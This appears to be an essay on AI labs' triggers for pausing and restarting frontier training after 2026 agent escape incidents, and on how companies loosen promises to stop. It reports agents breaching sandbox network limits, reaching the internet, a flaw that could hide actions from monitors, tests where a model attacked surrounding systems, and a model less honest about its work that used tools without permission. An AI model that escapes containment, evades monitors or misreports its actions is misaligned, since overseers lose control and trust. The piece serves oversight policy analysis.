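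OpenAI built one test directly from the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the original evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. Recreating a failure is one of the best ways to check a repair, but a model may recognise the set-up, especially if it is copied from a well-known incident. Good behaviour by one model is also weak evidence about the next model or about gaps in the network around it.

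### Thirty minutes became two and a half hours

In August, OpenAI also wrote the most precise trigger in its published safeguards. Software checks the activity of its most capable models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

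This rule contains all six parts of a trigger. It also applies the cannot-rule-out standard, which suits a single training run because pausing one unnecessarily does little harm.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in an environment without live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

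If this was the kind of alert that the August rule covers, the staff took five times as long as the rule allows. They seem to have been slow because they read the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that nothing serious had happened. A written response should therefore tell the person on duty to stop the run by hand whenever the automatic stop fails, and to find out later whether that was necessary.

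OpenAI has since made the stop itself faster. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, though someone still has to give that instruction. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room itself fails, no job can get any output. This removes one source of confusion, because a broken switch no longer lets work continue.

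### Who checks the repairs before a restart?

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Only 23 days had passed since the August restart.

OpenAI's written safety case for the training did contribute to this second pause. It depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was now plainly false. However, OpenAI says it "subsequently decided" on the wider pause, so the safety case showed which assumption had failed but doesn't seem to have determined the response. A better safety case would list, beside each assumption, the work that must stop if that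 assumption fails.

The restart condition was clearer than in August, because OpenAI announced it during the pause. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then have teams try to breach the defences. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It had set teams of AI agents to try to escape its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and concluded that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from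 the monitors.

This was a serious search, but the conclusion is modest. It leaves room for a route that takes some effort, and finding so many flaws is also a reason to suspect that others remain. Wildlife biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many animals they have missed. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the marked animals turn up in a second catch. A company could do the same with two teams that search separately for flaws. Suppose one finds 20 and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws there are:

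> estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to miss the hardest ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. The estimate could still justify refusing a restart, because a company that expects at least five undiscovered flaws knows it should keep looking.

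Outsiders had little chance to check the restart. OpenAI disclosed it about three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

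Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that even with the pause over, OpenAI will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. Here too, OpenAI alone makes that judgment. Replacing a halt with a restriction is a good way to restart when some doubt remains, because the work can continue without the part that caused the problem.

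A clause for this kind of incident could read:

> If an agent in training reaches any outside system without permission, the person on duty will stop the run within 30 minutes. Within 24 hours, the company will stop every other run that relies on the same safeguard. Safety research may continue on computers with no outside connection. Runs may restart when two teams that did not build the safeguard have separately searched it for flaws, the company has repaired every flaw they found, and an outside reviewer has confirmed the repairs. If the halt lasts more than 30 days, the company will publish the reasons.

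The outside reviewer will slow the restart, and a company losing money every day will resent the delay. But OpenAI had expected its August repairs to hold, and an independent check might have found the gap before the agent did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the new safety cases

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done for the user. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

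Jain's account includes no score at which a release had to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may be right, and it is reassuring when the same decision is good for both business and safety. But the decision would have been harder if customers had liked a model that rarely stopped to ask permission. A company could easily write down in advance that no new version may be released if it does worse than the current one on agreed tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. OpenAI already had both models' results, so this trigger would have required no new measurements.

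By November, OpenAI had turned some of its decisions into standing rules, including one that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Staff can't overlook this trigger, because they know when they want to start using a model. It doesn't help with problems that arise in the middle of a stage, as both of the 2026 escapes did. For those, OpenAI relies on its monitors and its ability to stop a job quickly.

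OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In its September guidelines, it asks for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for a record of dissenting views. thezvi would also involve the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. His more important objection is that the company should treat an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Before the September agent found the gap, it tried and failed to reach other search engines and a chatbot directly. A trigger based on attempts could have stopped the run while the restrictions were still holding. Such a trigger would also cause many more stops, because an agent that meets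 an obstacle often tries something else, and most of those attempts are harmless.

Four outside groups agreed on 16 November to assess OpenAI's work from the inside, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine specific claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. This could provide an independent check on the safety cases' assumptions. For a rejected claim to work as a trigger, OpenAI would also have to commit to stopping specific activities in response.

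### Anthropic stopped less

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic argued in mid-August that developers would not have to pause work on its most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might have different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

Anthropic did stop some work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a company can pause the environments it considers dangerous and keep training its models in others. A narrow halt disrupts less work, so a company may be more willing to use one on weak evidence. A narrow halt works only if the company knows where the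 danger is. In July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it believed was riskiest, but the agents escaped during an evaluation.

### How companies loosen a promise to stop

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

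OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk doesn't increase.

The case for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. The world would then get the same dangerous model a few months later, from people who took fewer precautions. A promise that a company would have to break in a close race also provides little assurance, and stating the exception beforehand may be more honest.

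The exception applies when no company has a significant lead, but that is also when companies take the greatest risks and a pause is necessary. Each company also judges its own lead. In September, thezvi thought that Anthropic was clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5 and urged it to hold back its next large models until the end of the year or until a rival caught up. Anthropic could have disagreed about the size of its lead, and no outsider could have settled the question.

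OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase is stricter, but nobody can measure overall risk well enough to apply it with confidence. An exception for competitors might be defensible in a trigger about what customers can do with a model, because a rival's equally capable model may reduce the extra harm they can do with this one. But the exception does not belong in a trigger about whether the developer can contain the model, because an agent that escapes from a company's own training environment adds to the damage however careless other companies are.

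OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its exception in August. It paused while its main rival argued that no pause was necessary, and Astra came out several weeks late. This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, though a delay of weeks is much easier to bear than a delay of a year.

US land agencies have loosened their commitments for different reasons. In 2005 and 2008, the Forest Service rewrote its planning rules in the name of adaptive management, arguing that it needed to respond faster to new science. Schultz and Nie note that the new rules also removed some of the firmest standards for holding the agency accountable, including one on the viability of wildlife populations. A federal court found that the 2005 rules broke three laws. Anthropic's change may have been better justified, but no comparable law let anyone ask a court to review it.

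Companies could find it easier to keep a promise to stop if their rivals had to make the same one. But rivals that agree among themselves to hold back products may be breaking competition law. A court order or a statute would avoid that problem. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, and OpenAI replied that it was open to industry-wide policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

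Until a rule binds all AI companies, each company can at least limit how it changes its own promises. It could give 90 days' public notice before weakening any consequence of meeting a trigger, and rule out changes to a trigger that someone has already declared met. The company could still correct a bad rule, but not while it has a stopped training run it wants to restart.
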